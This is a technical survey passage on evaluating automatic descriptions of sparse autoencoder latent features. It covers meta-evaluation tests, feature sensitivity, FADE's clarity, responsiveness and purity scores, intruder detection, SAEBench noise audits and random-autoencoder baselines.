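Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests of the statistics used to score descriptions. Both start from the correct labels for a neuron. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. A statistic passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over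 90% of the neurons. They ran the tests on eight sets of neurons and probes from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Only five of the 18 statistics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives results for some of the 18. The middle columns show the share of real neurons on which the score fell, and the last column shows the results of a separate test on neurons of known function.

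| Statistic | Labels removed | Labels added | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

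Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision fell on about half of the neurons, as expected by chance. The last row shows the effect of the sampling that Bills and colleagues introduced with simulation, in which half of the 50 inputs came from the most active 0.2% and the rest were random. The statistic is the same as in the row above, but the large share of active inputs makes it behave more like recall. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of sampling in their automatic scores for latent features.

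Adding labels only crudely imitates a broad description, whose errors are usually related to the true concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real categories, replacing a class of images with the next broader class in a dictionary of word meanings. The same statistics passed and failed, though balanced accuracy was a partial exception. It now fell on 65% of neurons instead of none, perhaps because many real categories are more than twice as large as the class they contain.

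A statistic that passes on average can still fail in particular cases. When labels were removed, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons in the final layer of a network that classifies scenes. The expected fall in F1 is small when the threshold for "active" marks far fewer inputs than the concept covers, so random variation can outweigh it. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant shift in activations. Adding 1 to every activation of one set of neurons cut its score on the known-function test from 0.90 to 0.04. This should matter little for a sparse autoencoder, whose latent features are nearly always at zero. In the 10,000-passage example, cosine similarity is 0.90 for A and 0.45 for B, almost the same as correlation.

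### Neurons of known function

Each neuron in the final layer of a classifier stands for one class, so this is a rare case where the right description is known. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every neuron with every candidate description and checked whether the right pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and near 0 for a random one. Averaged over ten set-ups, correlation did best with 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall.

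The average understates how weak recall is. When the 1,000 ImageNet classes were the only neurons and descriptions, recall scored 0.999, about as well as correlation. When 400 broader categories were added, recall fell to 0.08 while correlation stayed at 0.94. A broad category covers all the strongest inputs of a neuron that stands for one of its classes, so recall gives both descriptions the same score. A benchmark without overly broad descriptions would not have revealed this flaw.

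Correlation may not outperform other scores on latent features. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from other units, and none of the units they tested came from a sparse autoencoder. Correlation also gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose that the latent feature in the example has the value 10 on ten of its active passages and 1 on the other 90. A description that covers only the ten strong ones has a correlation of 0.96, while one that covers exactly the 100 active passages has 0.57. Their F1 scores are 0.18 and 1.00. The missing-labels test can't reveal this bias because it removes labels without regard to activation strength. F1 on a representative sample is better for testing a claim about when a latent feature is active at all. A large gap between F1 and correlation suggests that the description fits only the strongest activations.

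### Do similar texts activate the latent feature?

Measuring precision requires texts that fit a description but might not activate the latent feature. Random samples contain few such texts, so researchers can write them instead. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated texts without using a description. For each latent feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activated it, including the ten with the strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same traits. Feature sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the latent feature.

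Tian and colleagues left the description out of the prompt so that a bad one could not lower the result. In early trials, adding an automatic description had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent feature. They attribute this to descriptions sometimes being too general, which is some direct evidence that overly broad descriptions occur in practice. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* also supports this, estimating that an average description supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its latent feature.

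The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million latent features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latent features that met the conditions for the test, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. A latent feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is like the case of description B. Its examples have an obvious theme, but it is inactive on most other texts with that theme. The interpretability score can stay high in this situation because it was the share of passages that a judge classified correctly.

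To check whether the generated texts were simply bad imitations, annotators compared texts with a latent feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real texts. Only one generated text seemed unrelated. The sample is small and one of the researchers helped annotate it, but a large difference in quality would probably have shown. Eight of the interpretable latent features had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, this may be because the generated passages began with the crucial words, without any context before them.

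The 6% may not be typical of the whole autoencoder. Tian and colleagues excluded latent features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the examples were cut to short snippets. In the widest autoencoders, these exclusions removed 79% of the latent features examined. The remaining latent features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latent features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

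Paraphrases are a harsher test because they keep the meaning and change the words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 that keep only the k latent features with the highest activations for each token. As they increased both width and k, the share of latent features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare ones, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. When they varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share for rare latent features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the width made almost no difference. Many rare latent features are only just among the top k, so a slight change in wording can move another latent feature above them.

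This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in autoencoders with more active latent features. But they averaged over all the latent features they tested, used new texts instead of paraphrases, and mostly studied autoencoders that did not select a fixed number of latent features for each token. Huang and colleagues also call a latent feature "rare" when it is active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations they sampled, which is frequent for a large autoencoder.

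*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a latent feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. The latent feature whose strongest activations all fall on "forever" should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces "forever" with "always". A drop in activation after this paraphrase counts against the description "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but not against the description "forever".

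### Why generated texts favour narrow descriptions

Generated texts can show that a description is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. In the example, a description C could cover 20 of the 100 active passages and no silent ones. If the latent feature responds to generated passages as it does to natural ones, every passage written from C activates it, so C scores 1.00 and A only 0.90. But C's F1 is 0.33, the same as B's, because C misses 80% of the active passages.

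Oikarinen and colleagues find the same bias in tests that compare generated inputs with ordinary data. These tests label an input as positive only if a generator produced it from the description, so ordinary inputs that also fit the description lack positive labels. The statistics that tolerate these missing labels are the ones that fail the missing-labels test, so they can't detect a description that is too narrow either.

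Feature sensitivity has this limit as well, even though it uses no description. If a latent feature responds to both citations and Korean text but all 15 examples are citations, the new texts will be citations too, and its sensitivity can be perfect. This is more likely because ten of the 15 examples are chosen for how strongly they activate the latent feature. We therefore learn little from a high sensitivity about what else activates the latent feature, but a low one is more informative because it means the latent feature did not activate on texts that closely resemble its strongest examples.

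Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combining the two in F1, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues did for neurons in 2023. For C, recall on the 100 active passages would be 0.20, which would expose the problem. Precision is harder to trust because it depends on which texts the generator produces. A language model asked for passages that fit B may keep producing the most typical cases. If those are the ones that activate the latent feature, B's measured precision would be much higher than 0.20.

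## When a score is low, is the explanation or the encoder at fault?

A description can score low because it poorly describes a latent feature that follows a clear pattern. The feature may instead follow no simple pattern, in which case every short description will score low. Or the description may be right, but the judge can't apply it. The fixes are, respectively, to rewrite the description, retrain the autoencoder or replace the judge, but the score alone doesn't show which is needed.

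Changing one part of the test at a time helps to separate them.

| Cause of the low score | New description, same judge | Same description, better judge | Examples alone, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor description | Score rises | Little change | People see a pattern |
| No simple pattern | Little change | Little change | People see no pattern |
| Weak judge | Little change | Score rises | People see a pattern |

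The latent feature for words containing "buff" fits the first row. A broader description scored much higher on detection than the original, which is enough to prove that the original was at fault. But many failed attempts to find a better description don't prove that the encoder is at fault, because a good description may exist that nobody has tried. This is why some researchers also score descriptions written by people.

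A low score can also be due to chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between latent features. When new activating examples were drawn for the same latent features, this share was only 0.18 for detection on one language model and 0.07 on another. For simulation it was about zero. Average scores hardly changed, so the problem is visible only in the scores of individual latent features. If the draws are independent, averaging the scores from about 14 of them would raise a share of 0.18 to 0.75, which the paper calls good. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test before looking for the cause of a low score.

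*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for sorting such failures and applies it to 16,384 latent features. Researchers first compare pairs of similar latent features. They then check descriptions written by three language models against the activating examples and three scores before deciding what went wrong. A description may have missed a surface pattern, such as a word ending, or a context, such as a topic, or the latent feature may activate on examples with nothing in common.

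Comparing pairs of latent features catches a fault that is hard to see in one feature at a time. Two features can split a concept such as mathematics for no apparent reason, each activating on some mathematical terms and not on others. Each looks clear in isolation, but "mathematics" is too broad a description for either, and no better wording exists. Agreement between the three writers is weaker evidence, because they may agree on the same narrow description if they all see only the strongest activations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the writers may share biases, and use the scores as a second check.

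*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 descriptions that a judge had scored as zero after comparing them with existing descriptions. It attributed 27% of the failures to the new description, 43.5% to a poor existing description, 11% to the judge, and 18% to the difficulty of predicting a sparsely active latent feature. A test against the encoder's own output wouldn't depend on existing descriptions. Without those cases, the new description accounts for about half of the remaining failures, the latent feature for about a third, and the judge for about a fifth. These rough proportions come from the worst scores in one study, so they may not hold for middling scores.

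### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four. A language model acts as the judge throughout.

Clarity measures whether one can use the description to write texts that activate the latent feature. The judge writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare their activations with those of randomly chosen natural texts:

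clarity = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the activation on a random text written from the description, a_n is the activation on a random natural text, and P is the probability that a_c exceeds a_n. Clarity is 0.90 if a_c is larger in 95% of pairs, and zero if it is larger in 50%. Ties should count as half, since a sparse latent feature is zero on most texts.

Responsiveness applies the same formula only to natural texts. The researchers sample texts with high and low activations, and the judge rates how strongly each one expresses the description, from 0 to 2. They discard the texts rated 1 and compare the activations of those rated 0 with the activations of those rated 2.

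Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit the description. It is the area under the precision-recall curve when the latent feature's activation is used to predict the judge's rating, which is treated as the truth. This swaps precision and recall from their definitions in the previous section, so purity falls when a description is too narrow and is perfect when a description fits every text.

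The fourth score is called faithfulness, but it has a different meaning from Jacovi and Goldberg's term. It measures whether changing the latent feature makes the language model write about the described concept. Let R₀ be the share of continuations that express the concept when the latent feature is set to zero, and R the highest share that any other setting achieves. Then

faithfulness score = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

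with negative values counted as zero. If the share rises from 10% to 40%, the score is 0.33.

The first three scores are the useful ones for finding a fault on the encoder's side. Puri and colleagues illustrate them with four examples.

| Scores | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Activates on "under someone's belt", described as "belt" | Description not specific enough |
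| Lower clarity and purity | Activates on "each" and on many unrelated words | No simple pattern |
| Low purity | Description names the main concept, but the feature also activates on others | Several patterns, or an incomplete description |
| Low responsiveness and purity | Description is too broad | Description |

The "belt" example shows why measuring clarity requires texts written for the purpose. In the sample of natural texts, those that mention a belt and those that activate the latent feature are mostly the same texts. But a model asked to write about belts will write about leather belts and seat belts, and those texts leave the latent feature at zero.

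The description in the last row was probably wrong as well as broad. Breadth alone can't lower purity, so the judge must also have failed to find the concept in many of the strong activations.

Low purity can result from an incomplete description rather than a fault in the encoder. Puri and colleagues allow a latent feature to respond to unrelated things as long as the description names them all. A feature that activates on citations and Korean text would have low purity with the description "citations" and high purity with "citations or Korean text". Whether it is a good latent feature with a long description or a bad one depends on what people want from the autoencoder.

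In the main experiments, Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer at a time. The table gives averages for ordinary neurons in Gemma 2 2B and for latent features of autoencoders trained on the same model. The researchers generated the "new" descriptions with their own prompts, and the others come from Neuronpedia.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
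| Neurons, new descriptions | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16,000 latent features, new descriptions | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 16,000 latent features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000 latent features, new descriptions | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 65,000 latent features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The autoencoders' latent features have higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity. Many of the features have descriptions that, as in the "belt" example, are close but too imprecise to produce activating texts. New descriptions raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 with the encoder unchanged, so the library's descriptions caused part of the low score. The wider autoencoder did worse with both sets of descriptions. Puri and colleagues suggest that it divides concepts more finely, which makes them harder to describe exactly.

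Further effort on the descriptions brought smaller gains. Giving the writer 50 activating examples instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60, and using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini raised it from 0.58 to 0.61. The remaining fault may lie with the latent features, or this way of writing descriptions may just have reached its limit. The evidence that the units themselves are at fault is stronger for the neurons in layer 12, which had a clarity of 0.44 and a purity of 0.43. Manual inspection of 50 of these neurons showed that many responded to several unrelated things.

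A high score on one measure can hide such faults. The 10% of Llama 3.1 8B neurons with the best simulation scores were only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity.

None of the four scores separates out the effect of the judge, which both writes and rates the texts. Puri and colleagues compared judges separately, using GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. On texts that clearly expressed the concept, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched the reference 79% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B's matched 70% of the time. Each model matched it on fewer than half of the borderline texts, which is a good reason to discard those texts. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong, but a judge that misses clear cases will lower the score of a correct description.

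### Finding the intruder

A more direct way to rule out the explanation as the cause of a low score is to test the latent feature without an explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show the judge five short passages. Four activate the latent feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latent features but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

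All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent feature's range of activations, and markers show which tokens are active. The intruder has markers around random tokens, so the judge can't identify it by a lack of markers. The score is the judge's average accuracy over all ten levels of activation.

This rules out the writer of the description, the writer's prompt and ambiguous wording as causes of a low score. It also allows for patterns that people recognise but can't easily express. But the test still relies on a judge, so it can't distinguish a latent feature that has no pattern from one whose pattern the judge fails to see. Paulo and Belrose therefore did the task themselves for 56 latent features from four autoencoders trained on a small language model.

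They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latent features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This is close to the correlation of 0.87 between two people on a smaller set of 40 latent features, although each person saw only three to five prompts per latent feature.

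The language model mostly scored lower than the humans, so some latent features that seem unclear when a model judges them are clear to people. The judge's size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, hardly better than chance, so using it alone would have made most of the latent features seem unclear.

The human figures are limited because the raters were the researchers themselves, who know what latent features tend to look like, and because they saw only 10 to 20 prompts for most latent features. With 15 prompts and a true accuracy of 65%, the measured accuracy would often be off by 12 percentage points or more. The correlation is good evidence that a strong model can replace human raters when comparing many latent features, but not that the model or the raters can reliably judge a single one.

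Human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. A latent feature that scores well on the intruder test but badly on detection is a natural candidate for a new description. However, the intruder test, unlike detection, marks the active tokens, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the markers.

A good intruder score also doesn't require a single pattern. Suppose a latent feature activates equally often on citations and Korean text, and a judge picks whichever passage resembles none of the others, guessing if there are several. With two passages of each kind, or four of one kind, the intruder is easy to find. With three of one kind and one of the other, the judge has to guess between two. The expected accuracy is

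0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75

With four unrelated topics instead of two, it would still be about 0.46, more than twice chance. The test is best at identifying latent features with no pattern, while purity is better at showing that one description covers only part of what a latent feature responds to.

### Heatmaps of separate latent features

A heatmap can also be hard to read because its latent feature mixes several properties of the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that training the autoencoder to keep these properties apart doesn't reliably make the heatmaps more distinct.

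They used variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a range of likely codes instead of a single one. A setting called β controls how strongly training pushes for disentanglement, where each latent feature follows a separate property. They trained 120 autoencoders on handwritten digits and another 120 on simple shapes, with β at 1, 5 or 10. For each autoencoder, they drew a heatmap for every latent feature and measured how strongly the heatmaps correlated with each other.

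As β increased, the heatmaps became slightly less similar on the digits, which is an improvement, but more similar on the shapes. The rank correlations between β and similarity were −0.15 and 0.43, respectively. On each set of images, even the autoencoder with the most distinct heatmaps produced heatmaps that were hard to interpret.

A simplified encoder shows how latent features for separate properties can have the same heatmap. It receives the left edge l and the right edge r of a shape and computes

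position = (l + r) / 2

size = r − l

The two latent features, position and size, are completely separate properties, but each depends equally on both edges, so heatmaps that show only the strength of the influence would be identical. If the left edge stays at 2 and the right edge moves from 6 to 8, the position changes from 4 to 5 and the size from 4 to 6. Both heatmaps would therefore pass a perturbation test that alters the edges.

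Scoring heatmaps one latent feature at a time can show whether each heatmap is accurate, but not whether the latent features are distinct or what they represent. Similar heatmaps aren't a sign of a bad encoder, and a heatmap shouldn't lose points because it works equally well for another latent feature. To tell whether a latent feature represents position or size, one has to change one of those properties directly. For example, moving both edges by 2 changes the position but leaves the size at 4.

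Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that combining the heatmaps loses no interpretable information about individual latent features. That is reasonable for someone trying to read a latent feature's meaning from its heatmap, but separate scores are still useful because the latent features with the largest values dominate a combined heatmap.

### Descriptions of what a latent feature does

A description can also fail a test of the encoder because it describes something other than the encoder. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) list the tokens that each latent feature promotes in the language model's output, then compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce the listed tokens when the researchers raise the feature.

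One latent feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 has forms of "primary" as its listed tokens, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Another, in a late layer, has forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising the second feature made the model write about a girl's messy hair. "Hair" describes this effect well, but a judge who used it to predict which tokens activate the feature would probably be wrong nearly every time. The feature may still have a clear input pattern, such as the words that tend to come before "hair".

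Latent features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model's layers, they tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reverses. A researcher who applied the same output-based descriptions to every layer and tested them on the encoder would wrongly conclude that the later latent features were worse.

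In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) trace the difference to the autoencoder's weights. A latent feature's encoder and decoder weights can relate to different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, encoder weights commonly relate to coherent groups of tokens in early layers but almost never do after the first third of the layers, while decoder weights commonly do so towards the end. In Gemma 2, the two mostly agree, partly because the model uses the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. An output-based description is therefore a better guide to the encoder in some models than in others.

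Liu and Deng also found latent features that influence where the next layer attends. Setting these features to zero changed the next layer's attention far more than setting comparable ones to zero. Such a feature may match no recognisable group of tokens on either side, so any description based on token groups could score low, and the low score wouldn't show that the feature is noise.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description against both what activates a latent feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In their input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In their output test, they raise the activation of the feature and of two random others, one at a time, and have the model under study generate texts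 for each. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct.

Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those written from promoted tokens did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 autoencoders, 49% of the descriptions from activating texts passed the output test, compared with 57% of those from promoted tokens. Descriptions that combined both sources generally did better on both tests. Puri and colleagues found the same trade-off. Descriptions based only on promoted tokens scored highest on faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own descriptions) but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

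Output-based descriptions can still help to test the encoder. Some latent features seem dead because no text in the researchers' data activates them, which leaves no examples to describe or score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these features, based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. Among features from autoencoders trained on the model's main stream of activations, 62% responded to at least one prompt, compared with only 9% for autoencoders trained on the output of single layers. The features that responded had seemed dead because of gaps in the data.

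The output tests measure almost nothing about the encoder, because researchers set the latent feature's value by hand, using the encoder at most to choose the scale. With a different encoder and the same decoder, the latent feature could activate on entirely different texts and still get almost the same output score.

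## What properties should a good metric have, and how are metrics tested?

A metric for explanations can be faulty, and nobody has a set of correct explanations to check it against. Researchers therefore test a metric on cases where they know how its score should behave, which is called meta-evaluation. For example, shuffling an explanation should lower the score, and running the same test twice should give the same result.

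The table lists eight properties that a metric for scoring explanations of an encoder should have, and gives a test for each that can show when a metric lacks it.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the encoder, not the decoder | Shuffle the decoder's directions | Score changes |
| Beats a random reference | Score shuffled heatmaps, or descriptions of other latent features | Score stays high |
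| Penalises excess breadth and excess narrowness | Add or remove labels at random | Score doesn't fall |
| Ignores harmless rescaling of the code | Multiply one latent feature by ten and have the decoder undo it | Explanations change rank |
| Gives the same result when rerun | Repeat with new random samples | Scores vary as much as the differences of interest |
| Separates better from worse | Score encoders or explanations that differ in quality | Noise hides the differences |
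| Tracks the truth where people know it | Use neurons or data with a known answer | Wrong answers score as well as right ones |
| Predicts usefulness | Use the explanations for a task | Scores and results are unrelated |

A metric can meet several of these requirements and still be useless. For example, the number of letters in a description doesn't depend on the decoder, isn't affected by rescaling, and is the same every time it is counted.

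Most of the statistics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested failed either the test for overly broad explanations or the test for overly narrow ones. Rescaling is mainly a problem for the latent shift. It doesn't affect detection scores, because multiplying a latent feature by ten doesn't change whether it is above zero.

### Shuffled decoders and random encoders

Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. One test gives an autoencoder a description score, which is the average detection accuracy over a sample of its latent features.

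To see which tests depend on the decoder, Chanin shuffled its directions among the latent features and left the encoder unchanged. The description score stayed at 0.790, while the score on a test that edits the model's factual answers by changing latent features fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Chanin counts the unchanged description score as a failure because he wants to measure the whole autoencoder, but it is the correct result for a metric of encoder explanations, since the encoder did not change.

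Detection with EleutherAI's near misses might fail a test that shuffles the decoder's directions, because shuffling would change which passages count as near misses. Choosing near misses by which latent features are active on the same texts avoids this problem.

Chanin also gave an autoencoder random weights and set its threshold so that about as many latent features were active as in the original, roughly 125 per token. The random autoencoder's description score was 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. The gap is much larger than the variation between reruns, but 0.694 looks respectable to anyone who assumes that a meaningless encoder would score 0.5. EleutherAI's untrained autoencoder scored much closer to 0.5, so researchers have to measure a random autoencoder's score separately for every pipeline.

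A random encoder is a different kind of reference from a random description. A description that belongs to another latent feature is wrong and should score badly. But a random encoder still receives real activations from a language model, so some of its latent features may respond to recognisable kinds of text, and accurate descriptions of those features should score well. A high score for a random encoder therefore shows that the metric is a poor measure of whether the encoder has learned anything, though it may still score descriptions correctly.

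### Chanin's audit of the description score

Chanin sets five requirements for a score of an autoencoder's quality. The score should track the ground truth where it is known, rise during training, change little when rerun, differ between autoencoders by more than its noise, and rank them the same way under settings that ought to be interchangeable.

To measure rerun noise, he ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, which has 65,000 latent features and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Each run of the description score used 1,000 randomly chosen latent features. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation 0.004. Chanin turns this into the smallest difference between two single runs that one can trust at the 95% level:

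minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation, and the factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores. We use 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For the description score, the result is 0.016. Averaging three runs for each autoencoder would lower it to about 0.009.

Some of the noise comes from the choice of latent features. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, although fixing them made little or no difference on three other autoencoders. The standard deviation is also low because each run's score is an average over 1,000 features. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single feature is about 0.06. This is consistent with the finding in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that average scores are stable while individual scores are not.

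The description score also rose during training, as it should. Two other SAEBench tests fell in some of their settings, which would imply that training had made the autoencoders worse. A falling score is a useful warning that the metric may be flawed, but training only pushes an autoencoder to reconstruct its input from few latent features. If those features became harder to describe, an accurate description score should fall.

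The description score did less well at telling autoencoders apart. Chanin first compared four that he had made very different by using two architectures and two levels of sparsity. For each metric, he divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one training checkpoint to the next. This signal-to-noise ratio was 1.8 for the description score and 14.2 for the reconstruction error. It was between 5.4 and 6.6 for a test, run on 113 datasets, of how well a few latent features can classify texts. At a ratio of 1.8, Chanin considers picking a winner from a single checkpoint close to a coin flip.

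He then trained four variants of one architecture, differing in a single setting, three times each. The choice of variant accounted for only 16% of the variance in description scores, while retraining the same variant accounted for 11% and fluctuation between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% about one time in fifty, so the 16% is weak evidence of a real difference. Chanin also examined 34 scores, and one of them could easily exceed 10% by luck, which weakens the evidence further. The best variant was the same in two of the three rounds of training but different in the other.

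The minimum reliable difference of 0.016 is therefore too small a threshold for comparing designs. It shows whether two particular autoencoders differ, but training either design again would produce an autoencoder with a different score.

A description score may fail to separate the four variants because their latent features are about equally easy for people to describe, in which case a good score should be unable to separate them. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order every time, but that doesn't mean their features differ in how well people can describe them. Testing whether a score can detect such differences requires autoencoders that are known to have them.

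### Why synthetic data can't settle it

A metric can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing, and rerunning it won't reveal the problem. Chanin checked for this with his synthetic activations, which he built from 16,384 known directions. He included a perfect autoencoder, whose latent features match those directions exactly. One SAEBench test measures how well one can remove a misleading association by switching off latent features. It scored the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

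The synthetic data also showed that a test of the encoder may track the decoder's quality more closely than the encoder's. For single known directions, the accuracy of classifiers built on a few latent features had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 with how well the decoder had recovered the directions. The correlations with how accurately the encoder activated the right latent features were lower, ranging from −0.22 to 0.46 depending on how many latent features the classifier used.

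This test doesn't work for the description score, because the synthetic activations come with no text and their directions have no meaning to describe. The closest substitutes are the neurons of known function that Oikarinen and colleagues used, and simulated latent features that follow a written rule, such as being active on every Arabic character. Both are simpler than most latent features of a real sparse autoencoder, so a metric that works on them could still fail on more complex features.

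### Comparing trained and partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the language model's own concepts. On synthetic data, three of the four designs tested reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

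For real activations, where the right directions are unknown, they built three partly random autoencoders.

| Baseline | Random part | What training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions, fixed | The whole encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, kept close to their random start | The whole encoder, and the decoder within limits |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights, fixed | Activation thresholds and the decoder |

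In the soft-frozen version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. After each training step, the researchers moved any direction whose similarity had fallen below 0.8 back to that limit.

They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B's activations from 500 million tokens. For the description score, they sampled 200 latent features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o mini described each feature using up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then judged 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 random passages where it was inactive. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90, and the best baseline, the one with the soft-frozen decoder, scored 0.87.

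Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match trained autoencoders. For the description score, their evidence is a single run. In Chanin's runs with 200 latent features, the standard deviation was about 0.010, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The observed gap of 0.03 is roughly twice that, and could be chance or a small but real advantage for the trained autoencoder.

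The baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because

0.8² + 0.6² = 1

Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder could learn a great deal within the limit. The reconstructions suggest that it did, since the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance and a fully frozen decoder at most 57%. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start will almost never have a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given concept's direction, but this doesn't rule out reaching a similarity of 0.6 through training.

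More importantly for explanations of the encoder, the baseline that nearly matched the trained autoencoder had a trained encoder. The description score depends only on when latent features are active, which the encoder determines. This baseline would therefore be expected to score highly if its encoder had learned recognisable patterns, and its descriptions may be accurate. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latent features scoring above 0.7.

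The result shows that a high description score is not evidence that the decoder's directions are the ones the language model uses, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are unfaithful, or that a random encoder is as easy to describe as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and reporting the gap separately for each test. That seems worthwhile, because a gap above a baseline is easier to interpret than a score of 0.90 alone.

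### Do higher description scores go with better steering?

One common use of latent features is steering, which means adding a latent feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares description scores with steering results for 90 autoencoders, made from three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, the researchers steered with 100 latent features. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the described concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean

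3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

so a text that fails completely on one rating gets a score of zero.

Across all 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between description score and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher description score is therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

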